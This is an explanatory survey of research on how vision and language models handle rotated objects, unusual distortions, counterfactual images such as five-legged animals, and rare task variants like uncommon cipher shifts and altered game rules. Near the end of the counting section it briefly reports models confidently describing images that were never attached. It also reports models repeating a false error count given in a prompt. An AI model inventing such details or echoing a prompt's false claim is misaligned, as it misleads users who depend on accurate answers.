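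Combining unusual conditions lowers accuracy further. When Abbas and Deny rotated objects about all three axes and also changed their size, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 percentage points. For most networks, multiplying the separate accuracies for rotation and resizing predicted the combined accuracy fairly well. A network that is right on 80% of rotated objects and 70% of resized ones would be right on about 56% (0.8 × 0.7) of objects that are both. Testing each change alone can therefore understate the problem in real scenes, where an object can easily be both distant and at an odd angle.

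Accuracy fell much less on real photographs. Abbas and Deny used about 10,000 pictures from CO3D, a collection made by workers who filmed everyday objects while walking round them. Accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2 pictures of the same categories, and four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on both. Abbas and Deny point out that someone walking round an object does not necessarily see it from every unusual angle. If unusual views lowered accuracy by 30 points and made up one picture in six, the average drop would be 5 points. The comparison is also less controlled than the one with rendered images, because the two sets of photographs show different objects in different places.

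Some views of an object would mislead anyone. EfficientNet mistook a hammerhead shark for another kind of shark when its head was hidden, and Abbas and Deny accept that a person would make the same mistake. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) separates views that hide an object's structure from views that are just uncommon. Only errors on the uncommon views point to a gap in what the model has learned. Researchers need to show the pictures to people to tell the two kinds of view apart.

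### People and models on the same rotated objects

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people and models on 147 rendered pictures of 51 objects. Each picture came with two possible names, so guessing would be right half the time. The 24 participants first saw each picture for either 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern that interrupts processing of the image. They later saw the same pictures with no time limit and took about two seconds on average. The researchers gave the same choices to five networks that process only images and seven models that also handle text.

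| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Vision-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, best vision-only network | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

Given time, people did as well on rotated objects as on upright ones, while the vision-only networks lost about 30 points. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly matched people, with Pro scoring 96.6%, but the other language-and-vision models did not. Claude 3 Opus got 45.8% of the rotated pictures right, which is worse than guessing between the two options. A score this low was possible because Ollikka and colleagues counted any other reply as wrong.

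#### How the pictures were chosen

Ollikka and colleagues warn that their selection of pictures may be unfair to networks. They had EfficientNet classify 180 random poses of each object, then included both poses it got right and poses it got wrong. The wrong name offered as an answer was usually EfficientNet's own mistaken guess or its second choice. EfficientNet was not in the comparison, but the other networks tended to fail on the same poses. The vision-only networks averaged 80.0% accuracy on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong.

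This bias can be roughly corrected. Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%, but its failures make up almost half of their rotated pictures. Weighting the two groups by how often they would occur among random poses gives

0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2% ≈ 76%

instead of 67%. The networks would still be more than 20 points behind people.

The other caveat is that the objects were computer models with no background. Only the rotation differed between the upright and rotated pictures, and the networks did well when the same objects were within 10 degrees of upright, so the artificial look cannot explain the drop. However, real surroundings can help or mislead a viewer, and the experiment did not measure how much.

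#### Why people need time

When people saw rotated objects for 40 milliseconds, they were about as accurate as the vision-only networks, and at 150 milliseconds they had recovered much of the lost accuracy. One possible reason is feedback within the brain. Signals seem to travel mostly forwards through the visual system for about the first 80 milliseconds, then later areas begin to send signals back to earlier ones. The flickering pattern would cut off this feedback in the 40-millisecond condition. People might also need longer to gather enough detail. Ollikka and colleagues discuss both ideas, but their experiment can't distinguish between them. The vision-only networks pass each picture through a fixed sequence of steps, so they can't spend longer on a difficult one.

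It is unclear why Gemini did so well. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that it may have learned from different data. Language-and-vision models also receive the two names together with the picture, so they may be able to check which one fits, much as people can. This alone wouldn't explain why Gemini did better than Claude, which received the names too.

### Error consistency

Two observers with the same accuracy may be wrong about entirely different pictures. To measure this, *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced error consistency, which is how far two observers err on the same items, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, then independent observers would both be right, or both be wrong, on this share of the items:

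expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ, compares this with the agreement actually observed:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

It is 0 if the observers agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. Suppose a person is right on 95% of pictures and a model on 90%. The expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%. If they actually agree on 90% of the pictures, κ is (0.90 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about 0.29. For 1,000 pictures, the numbers are:

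| | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 855 | 5 | 140 |
| Observed | 875 | 25 | 100 |

The person and the model agree on 900 of the 1,000 pictures, but only 25 of the person's 50 errors are also among the model's 100. Because their accuracies differ, κ could not reach 1. Even if the model's 100 errors included all 50 of the person's, κ would be only 0.64.

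The example also shows why the measure needs a lot of data. With 100 pictures instead of 1,000, the whole difference would come from two or three shared errors. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated margins of error for a well-known comparison of people with 52 networks on distorted images. The margins were so wide that every model's range overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. Claims that one network's errors are slightly more human than another's therefore deserve little trust.

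#### What people and models get wrong

Ollikka and colleagues calculated error consistency for the vision-only networks and the people who saw each image for 40 milliseconds. Although both groups were about equally accurate on rotated objects, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than with people's. For example, the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, but most people recognised it even in a brief glimpse. The networks recognised a jellyfish that could have passed for a lampshade, and people did worse on it. After looking through the pictures, Ollikka and colleagues suspect that people in a hurry rely on an object's overall structure and networks rely on its details. They note that a proper test would have to vary structure and texture separately.

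Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared models' errors with people's over a much wider range of distortions. They graded each distortion by how much it lowered people's accuracy, because a given setting of blur may be far harder for people than a similar setting of contrast. They also separated out the distortions that reduced people to guessing, since people's errors on those pictures have little in common. On the rest, language-and-vision models had the most human-like errors overall, but no model's errors matched people's as closely as different people's errors matched each other.

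### LAION-C

Blur and JPEG damage were OOD for a model trained on ImageNet's clean photographs, but not for one trained on billions of web pictures, many of which are blurred or badly compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched the LAION collection for the kinds of distortion used in ImageNet-C and easily found similar pictures. This is domain contamination, where the training data includes a type of image that was meant to be new to the model at test time. A high score on ImageNet-C could now mean either that a model handles unfamiliar distortions well or that it saw similar ones in training.

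Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of which is another picture of a similar colour.
- **Glitched** shifts horizontal strips of the picture and their colours.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as bent vertical line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
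- **Stickers** pastes patches of other images over it.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes alternate squares of a grid much lighter or darker.

Each distortion was applied at five strengths to photographs in 16 broad categories, such as dog, chair and boat, which produced more than 130,000 images. Further training on the same distortions raised one model's accuracy considerably, which shows that the distorted images still contain enough information to identify the object.

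It is harder to establish how new the distortions are. Models score lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, but familiar distortions can also be difficult. By a statistical measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40. The measure relies on CLIP's representations of the images, so it shows that LAION-C is more unusual as represented by a model of that kind, but it can't rule out similar images on the web.

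Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people, who together completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory. Each person had 2.5 seconds to view a picture. The best models clearly beat the best people on stickers, geometric shapes and the luminance checkerboard. They were about level on the other three distortions, although people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Li and colleagues describe this as a reversal from a few years earlier, when people were far ahead.

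The comparison uses the best person and the best model for each distortion. This tends to favour the models, because there were 58 of them and only 19 people, and the best of a larger group is usually further above the group's average. An individual model can also do much better on some distortions than on others. One large model got 88.2% on the luminance checkerboard but only 24.6% on stickers.

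The models' mistakes had not become more like people's, either. Error consistency between models and people ranged from about 0 to 0.4, similar to results for older models. Li and colleagues think the models combine many clues, probably including the background. This may help when a sticker covers the object, but it also means that a model that outscores people overall may still fail on pictures that people find easy.

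### Whether unnatural images say anything about use

No camera produces a dog made of bent vertical lines, so developers who work on such test images may be solving a problem that users don't have. Taori and colleagues' results support this concern, since most of the techniques meant to make models robust gave little or no effective robustness on newly collected photographs.

Li and colleagues reply that their distortions stand in for challenges nobody has foreseen. A developer who notices that overturned chairs are missing from the data can photograph some, but can't collect examples of a problem nobody has thought of. An artificial distortion at least shows how a model reacts to something new.

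This reply assumes that a model that handles one surprise well is likely to handle others well, but the LAION-C results give little support for that. Models that all score well on ImageNet-C differ widely on LAION-C, so a model's performance on blur and noise is a fairly poor guide to its performance on stickers. The large model's scores also differ widely within one benchmark, at 88.2% and 24.6%. A developer using such tests as a warning should look at the weakest result as well as the average.

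A narrower use of distortions has better support: finding the pictures a model is likely to get wrong. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, wanted to predict which pictures a model would fail on once they had been printed or displayed on a screen and then photographed again under many camera and lighting conditions. For each picture that a model originally got right, they applied artificial corruptions and averaged the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. They then picked out the 20% of pictures with the lowest averages.

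Under mild conditions, these pictures accounted for 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on prints, averaged over 44 models. Choosing pictures at random would find about 20%, and choosing those on which the model was least confident before any distortion found 58% and 36%. So the corruptions added useful information, but they raised the share of failures found by only 9 percentage points in each case. A photograph of a screen is still an artificial situation. The method also ranks only pictures the developer already has, so it can't identify kinds of scenes missing from the collection.

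### Results for newer models

Language-and-vision models have improved greatly since Ollikka and colleagues' experiment, but small changes to a picture can still greatly reduce their accuracy. Saxena and colleagues applied 49 kinds of change to the pictures in MMBench, a broad set of multiple-choice questions about images. They tested 11 models with public weights, and the main results are averages for nine of them. Turning a picture upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 percentage points. A mild version of "glass blur", which jumbles nearby pixels as frosted glass does, lowered it by 8.1 points, while making the picture much darker lowered it by only 1.6. Enlarging pictures in a way that left artefacts caused the largest drops, of up to 34 points.

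How bad a picture looks to a person is therefore a poor predictor of how hard it is for these models. Saxena and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this directly, that spatial distortions reduce performance because the models process images in small square patches, and the distortions rearrange what each patch contains. Some of the drop from flipping may come from the test itself, because Saxena and colleagues kept the questions and answers fixed, and a mirror image can change the correct answer to a question about left and right.

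They also measured accuracy without the picture, which shows how much a test depends on seeing it. On MMBench, removing the picture lowered accuracy by 46.7 points, so turning it upside down lost about 22% of the picture's benefit. On MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions on academic subjects, removing the picture lowered accuracy by only 11.9 points. A model could appear robust there because it was answering mostly from the text.

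#### Orientation and viewpoint

A model can name a rotated object without correctly identifying which way it has turned. *RotBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify the rotation of 350 pictures, turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Models could tell when a picture was upright, and the stronger ones could tell when it was upside down, but none reliably distinguished clockwise from anticlockwise quarter turns. The information needed to do this seems to be present inside the models. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) examined the vision components that turn a picture into numbers, and found that a simple formula could recover the angle from those numbers to within 3 degrees on average. The chat models tested in the same study still failed at orientation tasks.

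Seeing objects from many sides during training may help models handle changes in viewpoint. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) tested people and models on finding the object that did not match in a set of pictures taken from different angles. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect answers score 100%, people scored 78.9% and VGGT, a model trained on multiple views of the same scenes, scored 83.0%. DINOv2, which learned from single images and serves as VGGT's vision component, scored only 28.5%. Many of the objects were abstract shapes with no name, so familiarity with the category can't fully explain VGGT's success.

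Models have quickly become better at combining views, but the problem remains unsolved. *MultiView-Bench* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on where one object was relative to another along three marked axes, using images of a simple 3D scene from six sides. On the hardest version, where guessing would give about 4%, accuracy ranged from 2.0% for GPT-4o to 63.3% for OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models scored 25.5 points higher on average with six views than with one. The test covers the layout of a scene, so a model could do badly on it and still recognise every object.

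#### Comparisons with people in 2026

People remain well ahead on some tasks that require putting scattered visual clues together. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests the ability to recognize what a whole picture shows when its parts give only local hints. On the same 60 items, two people averaged 66.67%, while Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30.00% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 18.33%. Two people are a small sample, though, and in one of the benchmark's 12 families of tasks, the best model scored 88.24% while people averaged 71.43%.

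How models compare with people also depends on how long people may look at the image. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 153 people to 960 questions about ordinary, undistorted benchmark images, and tested 20 models on the same questions. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question were right 66.9% of the time. Those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked were right 81.0% of the time. Thirteen models beat the group with limited viewing time, but only six beat the group with unlimited time, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna.

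People can do better than even the unhurried score. Kang and colleagues showed the images at a fixed size with no zoom, and many of the questions people missed were about small details in large pictures. On V*, a benchmark that tests such details, people scored 60.6% in this experiment, compared with 98.95% in the results published with the benchmark.

The errors also differed by type of model. Models like CLIP, which process the picture and the question separately, tended to miss the same questions as people who had only glimpsed the picture, with about as much overlap as their accuracy would predict. Models that process the picture and the question together, as current chat models do, made errors more like those of people who took their time, with more overlap than their accuracy alone would predict.

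## Inputs that contradict what models expect to see or read

A counterfactual image, such as a picture of a five-legged dog, can show whether a model has counted the legs or just given the usual answer. Unlike a rotated or distorted picture, it can be clear. Researchers have run similar tests with text by changing one rule in a familiar task or choosing problems with unlikely answers.

### Extra legs, stripes and rows

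The animals with an extra leg are one of seven sets of images in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known animals, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg, and people rejected any picture in which the number of legs was unclear. The researchers made altered logos in a similar way, such as an Adidas shoe with four stripes instead of three. They used code to draw flags with one star or stripe added or removed, chessboards with one piece missing or replaced, and game boards with an extra or missing row or column. The last two sets were optical illusions and grids in which one cell broke the pattern.

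Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the seven test sets, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched what is normally true of the subject. They answered only 2.12% of the questions about animals correctly.

The 17.05% figure is an average that gives the seven sets equal weight, including the illusions. The illusion questions are yes-or-no, and half of the illusions are in their original form, so the models' 50.87% accuracy on them is about what guessing would produce. Without the illusions, the average is about 11.4%. Some of the other tasks are also hard for people, whose accuracy with limited time ranged from about 45% to 96%.

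The models did little better when they didn't have to count. On questions such as whether a five-legged animal was "an animal with 4 legs", they were right 25.11% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Telling them to check their answers or to rely on the image alone helped only slightly.

Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of usual answers to 35.12%, which suggests that a familiar scene encourages the usual answer. However, for some of the flags and boards, the researchers changed the surroundings so much that the subject itself may have become harder to recognise.

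The vision components of these systems do seem to detect the extra leg. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the output of VLMs' vision components, and it recovered the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy. A classifier trained only to count legs may use the information better than a chat model can, but its success shows that the vision components retained information about the extra leg.

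### CounterCount

Models can also give a wrong count because they count poorly, and they generally count less accurately as the numbers grow. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, therefore kept most of the numbers small. They had an image generator draw a familiar subject and then change the number of one of its parts, keeping the rest of the picture the same. A rabbit might get four ears, or a car six wheels. They checked every pair by hand and had the generator redo any that failed. This produced 554 pairs of normal and changed images, covering 379 subjects.

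Each question offered four numbers, including the correct count and the usual one. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 16 models. Fourteen had public weights and came from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In the main runs, they turned off the models' option to reason before answering.

| | Normal images | Changed images |
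|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

On the changed images, 39.1% of the models' answers gave the usual count and 11.4% gave some other wrong number, so the usual count made up 77% of the errors. It would have made up about a third if the models had picked among the three wrong options at random. The answer format made little difference, since accuracy on changed images was 46.8% when the models had to write the number.

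Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal images, but on changed ones it did worse than Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). A ranking based on normal images would not show this, because a model that counts and a model that only recognises the subject give the same answer on those images.

Models wrongly gave the usual count 64–67% of the time when the generator had removed a part, such as a leg, and 22–36% of the time when it had added parts. Accuracy on changed images was 20% for insects and similar creatures and 82% for housing, possibly because real houses vary more. A cottage with three chimneys is uncommon, but a model's training data may well include one, whereas it probably includes very few four-legged spiders.

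The figures for people are majority votes of 25 annotators per image, so they are higher than a typical individual's score. If each annotator were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The real annotators were probably much better than that, because they had to score at least 87.5% on a qualifying test. The gap between people and models is therefore real, though one person alone might miss more than 2.5% of the changed images.

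#### Results for other recent models

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. On counting questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 93.2% on original images to 15.1% on altered ones, and Sonnet 4's fell from 84.1% to 19.5%. GPT-5 gave the expected but wrong answer on 84.5% of the altered images. On industrial images, however, GPT-5 scored higher on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%).

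Evidence on whether larger models do better is mixed. In *CounterCount*, accuracy on changed images rose with model size in most of the open-weight families but fell in Gemma-3. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, larger versions of two older families, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, tended to do worse than smaller ones. Training models to count seems to help. Two models trained this way, Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged 36.02% accuracy, about twice the average of the five leading models.

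GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, the newest commercial models in these comparisons, date from mid-2026 and ran without reasoning. Their scores can't show how later models perform, or how well these two would count with reasoning.

### Why models give the usual count

Alzahrani and colleagues tried five changes to find out what produced the usual answers. The table gives the average effects on the changed images, in percentage points.

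| Change | Models tested | Accuracy | Usual-count answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a general name for the subject | 16 | almost none | almost none |
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that images may be altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Allow reasoning | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Increase attention to the edited part | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

The first test replaced words like "parrot" with words like "animal". This had almost no effect, so the models must mostly have been recognising the subject from the picture. But words did add to the problem in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, where writing the subject's name on the image, such as "Adidas" above the four-striped shoe, lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points.

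The blurring test targeted that visual recognition by keeping the counted parts sharp while making the rest of the subject and the background hard to see. The modest gain suggests that recognising the subject causes some of the errors. It may understate the effect, because a sharp leg or feather can still be enough to identify the animal.

The models' average accuracy rose to 53.8% with a warning that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Human annotators given the same warning scored 97.8%, barely above the 97.5% of those without it. However, unlike the models, both groups of annotators had already seen six altered images in their entry test, so even the group without the warning had reason to expect oddities.

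The reasoning test covered only four models, two from Qwen3.5 and two from Gemma-4, with a single run of each. *Vision Language Models are Biased* had also found that reasoning helped only to a limited extent. Accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned longer, then declined. Long reasoning may not have caused the decline, because models may reason longest on the questions they find hardest. Letting o4-mini crop and zoom with software tools raised its accuracy only from 23.18% to 25.08%, partly because it used the tools on fewer than a third of the questions.

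The last test changed the models' internal calculations. When a model produces an answer, it gives each piece of the input a weight, called attention, that controls how much the piece contributes. In one Qwen model, the edited part received 35.2% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. In a Gemma model the difference was 19.6%. These are only correlations, so Alzahrani and colleagues also increased the attention directly. They multiplied the weight w on the edited part by a factor α and rescaled all the weights so that they still added up to one:

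new weight = αw / (αw + 1 − w)

With α = 3, a part that had received 2% of the attention would receive 0.06 / 1.04, or about 5.8%. They applied this increase only in the 5–10% of the model's attention units that already focused most on the edited part. In some versions, they also removed those units' attention to the rest of the picture.

Accuracy rose in all 14 models, even though they received no new information. The gains are best cases, because Alzahrani and colleagues tried 12 settings on each model and reported the best one. The method also needs a person to mark the edited part in advance, so it helps diagnose the problem but could not fix it in a product.

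None of the five changes recovered much more than a tenth of the 42-point fall. Even if the gains from blurring, warning, reasoning and attention added up, they would come to about 16 points. The tests support the idea that models recognise a subject and recall its usual count, but most of the gap remains unexplained. Weak vision may explain part of it. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) found that models of the GPT-4o period often couldn't identify what made one object in a photograph stand out from the others, a task in which knowing the usual count doesn't help.

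Models can also answer from expectation when there is no image. The Decoder reported on Phantom-0, a test of 200 questions about images that nobody attached. Models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases. With extra instructions of a kind common in model testing, the figure rose to 90–100%.

### Common and rare tasks in text

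Language models first learn by predicting the next word of web text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that this training should also affect how models perform other tasks. They predicted that models would do better on tasks common on the web, and on problems whose correct answer is a likely piece of text, even when a fixed procedure determines the answer.

One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. To decode a message with a shift of 12, number the letters from 1 to 26, subtract 12 from each, and add 26 if the result is below 1. The first word of one message was "Iqxx":

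| Coded letter | Position | Minus 12 | Decoded letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 9 | −3, so 23 | W |
| q | 17 | 5 | e |
| x | 24 | 12 | l |
| x | 24 | 12 | l |

The whole message reads "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The answer is fluent and happens to start with the right letter, and a user who couldn't check the cipher would have no reason to doubt it.

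GPT-4 decoded the same sentence perfectly when it was encoded with a shift of 13. The arithmetic is no easier, but people on web forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and McCoy and colleagues found it over 100 times more often in web text than a shift of 12. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common, the first because it is the simplest example and the second because Julius Caesar used it. GPT-4's accuracy was 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. If difficulty explained these results, accuracy with a shift of 2 should have been between the other two.

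GPT-4 showed the same preference on other pairs of tasks:

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Make a word from a list of words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Calculate with a formula | Multiply by 9/5, add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31: 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |

Sorting words into reverse alphabetical order may be harder in itself than sorting them alphabetically, so McCoy and colleagues also had GPT-4 sort numbers, where web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order. Reversing an order is therefore not always a problem for the model, so the rarity of reverse alphabetical order is a more plausible cause of its difficulty with words.

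#### Why a likely answer displaces the right one

The probability of the answer mattered even when the task stayed the same. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences from news articles but only 13% of sentences made of unlikely words in a scrambled order. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded text, and the second measures how likely the answer is as English. Only one answer fits in a shift cipher, so the first factor should be enough to determine it. But if a model has learned the cipher imprecisely, the first factor will give some weight to other answers too, and the second factor can then determine which one the model chooses.

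One message, for instance, contained the invented name "Annathon", which GPT-4 decoded as "Annabeth". As a made-up example, suppose the model scores the fit of "Annathon" to the coded text at 0.9 and that of "Annabeth" at 0.01. If "Annabeth" is 1,000 times more common in text, multiplying fit by relative frequency gives 0.9 for "Annathon" and 10 for "Annabeth", so the model picks the wrong name. A model that decoded the cipher perfectly would score the fit of "Annabeth" at zero, so its frequency would not matter.

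#### Reasoning models

In these experiments, the models were asked to answer straight away. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of them with a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem before answering. Performance on the rare tasks improved greatly. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

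The old pattern returned on harder tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters, it was noticeably better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely. The rare version of a task could also require more reasoning even when accuracy was the same. For example, o1 wrote much longer reasoning for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones.

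The o1 results date from 2024, so the 47% is a poor guide to current models. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the problem by running a short program. A program that shifts every letter back 12 places works equally well on a news report and on nonsense, though the model must still copy the output accurately.

### Familiar tasks under altered rules

A shift of 12 is a rare version of a task that has no standard version. Other tests use a task with a standard version, but the prompt states a different rule. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 11 tasks, including addition in bases other than 10.

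In base 9, each place is worth nine times the one to its right, and there is no digit 9. In the sum 27 + 35, the ones digits add up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so the last digit is 3 and the 1 carries. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63. Anyone who adds in base 10 out of habit will get 62.

Wu and colleagues first checked that GPT-4 understood the altered rule by asking for the next number after a given one. They then gave it two-digit additions:

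| GPT-4's accuracy | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next number | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Addition, step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Addition after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 mostly understood number bases other than 10 but often failed to add in them. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Worked examples closed most of the gap with base 10. GPT-4 also did worse at chess when the starting position changed. It judged whether an opening was legal with 87.8% accuracy under normal rules, but with 53.6% accuracy when the knights and bishops swapped starting places. Guessing would give 50%.

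Wu and colleagues considered whether the altered tasks were simply harder. For example, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and people might make mistakes in an unfamiliar base if they had to hurry. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that people could overcome this with enough time. They also found that models that did well under the normal rules usually did better than other models under the altered ones. This would be surprising if the models had only memorised answers, so some of their skill must carry over.

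#### The same board with a different winner

In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) showed models the same finished game boards under normal and reversed rules, which removed most of the difference in difficulty. The games were noughts and crosses, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes. In reversed noughts and crosses, a player who gets three in a row loses. The models had to name the winner or the loser, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

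The average accuracy of 14 models fell from 67.1% under normal rules to 52.5% under reversed ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 88.0% to 76.4%. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better under the reversed rules, rising from 66.8% to 71.7%. Some models seem to have ignored the reversal. On Dots and Boxes, the small model Molmo2-4B scored 71.7% under the normal rule and 22.7% under the reversed one. It would have scored 28.3% under the reversed rule if it had kept applying the normal one.

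Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" with the made-up words "KAP" and "POM". For example, the models had to identify KAP, defined as the player with fewer pieces. They scored 65.4% under the normal rules and 63.1% under the reversed ones, so the gap almost disappeared. It came back when Alam added to the prompt that KAP meant a favourable outcome. The boards and the logic were the same in every version, so the familiar idea of winning probably caused the gap.

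Working step by step raised accuracy to 85.0% under normal rules and 74.1% under reversed ones. Adding the neutral words changed these figures to 84.8% and 84.1%. Reasoning alone therefore made the models better at the games but left much of their preference for the usual rule in place. The gap also remained when a text drawing of the board replaced the picture, so difficulty reading the image can't fully explain it. Further training on one rule made models worse at the opposite rule, while training on both improved their performance more broadly.

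A prompt can also create an expectation that the input contradicts. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested what happens when a prompt overstates the number of errors in a passage. GPT and Claude models repeated the false number in 93–100% of their answers, while Gemini models never did. However, the Gemini models reported about two to three errors too few, whatever number the prompt gave.

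### When it makes sense to rely on expectation

A model's expectations are useful when the evidence is poor. If a blurry photograph seems to show a dog with five legs, the fifth is probably a tail, a shadow or another dog's leg, so "four" is the better answer.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. If one dog in 100,000 has five legs, a set of 10 million blurry photographs of dogs would include 100 five-legged ones. Suppose a viewer counts five legs on 90% of those dogs, but also mistakenly counts five on 5% of the four-legged dogs. That gives 90 correct counts of five and about 500,000 mistaken ones, so only about one in 5,600 counts of five is correct.

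With sharp photographs, the viewer might miscount only one four-legged dog in a million. There would then be about 10 mistaken counts of five alongside the 90 correct ones, so a count of five would be right nine times out of ten. Five-legged dogs are still just as rare, but the evidence is now strong enough to outweigh the expectation of four legs.

If half the dogs in a test have five legs, a count of five is right about 95% of the time, even with blurry photographs. Someone who learns that many pictures in a set are altered should therefore trust their own count much more. The warning in *CounterCount* gave the models this kind of information, though without saying how many images were altered, and it raised their accuracy by only 4.3 points. The images were also clear enough for people to count the parts almost perfectly. The success of the simple classifier on leg counts suggests that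 a model's vision component often contains enough information to count, although a model that sees poorly might still be right to rely on expectation.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to count a dog's legs instead of defaulting to the usual number. If one dog in 100,000 has five legs and the rest have four, a model that always answers "four" is right 99.999% of the time on randomly chosen dogs. A model that counts the legs in each picture will do worse if it miscounts more than one picture in 100,000.

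The most probable answer is also not always the most useful one. Suppose one machine part in 10,000 is missing a bolt, and a model that checks photographs of the parts detects every missing bolt but also wrongly detects one in 1% of good parts. In a batch of 10,000, it would detect a missing bolt in about 101 parts, only one of them faulty. Each of the 101 probably has all its bolts, so a model that always gave the most probable answer would let the faulty part through. If a missing bolt could cause an accident, it would be better for the model to report what it detected and for a person to recheck the 101 parts.

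## Training experiments on where robustness comes from

Testing a finished model can show that it fails on pictures of overturned chairs, but not which part of its training caused the failure. To find out, researchers train several models that differ in one respect, such as whether the training pictures include drawings, and give them all the same test. Any reliable difference in scores must then come from that one change. Training is expensive, so these models are usually much smaller than commercial ones.

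### Training on distorted images

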